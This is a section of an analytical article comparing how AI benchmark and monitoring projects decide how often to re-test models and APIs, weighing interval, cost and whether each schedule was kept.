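### Four ways to decide when to test again

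The table summarises the schedules. HAPI's cost is the estimate from its price list above.

| Evaluator | What it repeats | Interval | Stated reason | Known cost | Was the schedule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPI | Fixed tests of 18 APIs | A year, then six months planned | Changes seen within six months | About $5,200 per full wave | No later wave in its repository by July 2025 |
| DailyBench | A general benchmark on five models | Six hours | To monitor models continuously | $5 a day | No, ended after 40 days |
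| Artificial Analysis, speed | Speed, delay and errors | Six hours | None for the interval | Not published | Running, at half its earlier frequency |
| Artificial Analysis, endpoints | Accuracy of open-weight models at different hosts | "Periodically" | Hosts change their software | Not published | No interval to keep |
| Marginlab | 50 coding tasks | A day | Anthropic's 2025 faults | $100–150 a day at API prices | Active in 2026 |
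| AI Stupid Level | Coding, reasoning and tool use | Four hours to a day | Models change under the same name | Not published | Running in November 2026 |
| LiveBench | Replaces questions | A month | Contamination | Not published | No, gaps of up to four months by 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench | Adds contest problems | Every few months | Contamination | Not published | Six versions by 2025 |
| SWE-rebench | Adds software problems | About a month | Contamination | Not published | Active in 2025 |
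| ForecastBench | Issues new forecasting questions | Two weeks | Answers can't leak | Not published | Active in 2025 |
| MLPerf Inference | Rounds of submissions | Six months | Shared deadlines | Paid by the companies taking part | Kept in 2025 |

Most of these evaluators re-test at fixed intervals. Regular waves can find changes that nobody announced, and a wave that finds nothing still shows that the old figure holds. Readers can also see when a wave is missing. But a fixed schedule doesn't account for how often each service changes, so HAPI would have paid for the same facial emotion tests in every wave.

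Evaluators who test at each release spend their money when a change is certain. The Intelligence Index works this way, and so did HELM. This schedule suits a ranking, whose readers mostly want to know about new models, but it misses changes between releases. It also depends on someone continuing to add models, and Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* gives 1 June 2026 as the start of that project's maintenance mode.

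None of the evaluators in the table has published a rule that an alarm from a cheap detector starts a full wave, although Chauvin and colleagues recommend waiting for such an alarm and it is, in theory, the cheapest rule. AI Stupid Level uses its alarms to warn subscribers and redirect requests. Artificial Analysis comes closest. It investigates when its separate accounts get different results and may then measure the endpoint again, but that check is meant to catch providers who cheat.

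An evaluator can also set a budget first and work out the interval from it. DailyBench was run without this step, and its creator could have kept the $5 test going for years by running it weekly. Marginlab's 50 tasks a day look like a compromise of this kind, and the weekly and monthly totals recover some of the precision lost to the small daily sample. A budget makes a series more likely to survive, but the resulting interval may still be too long. If the money allows only one wave every two years, and the API changes about once a year, the figure will be out of date more than half the time.

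HAPI is the only project in the table that justified its interval with a measurement, which was how much its APIs had changed in about six months. None of the others has published a calculation that weighs the price of a wave against the rate of change and the harm from an outdated figure. Marginlab gives the size of the shift it needs to see for each number of tasks, AI Stupid Level tuned its alarm limits on past scores, and Artificial Analysis repeats questions until its error margins are narrow. All three explain how precise a single result is, but not why the next one should come after six hours, a day or a month.
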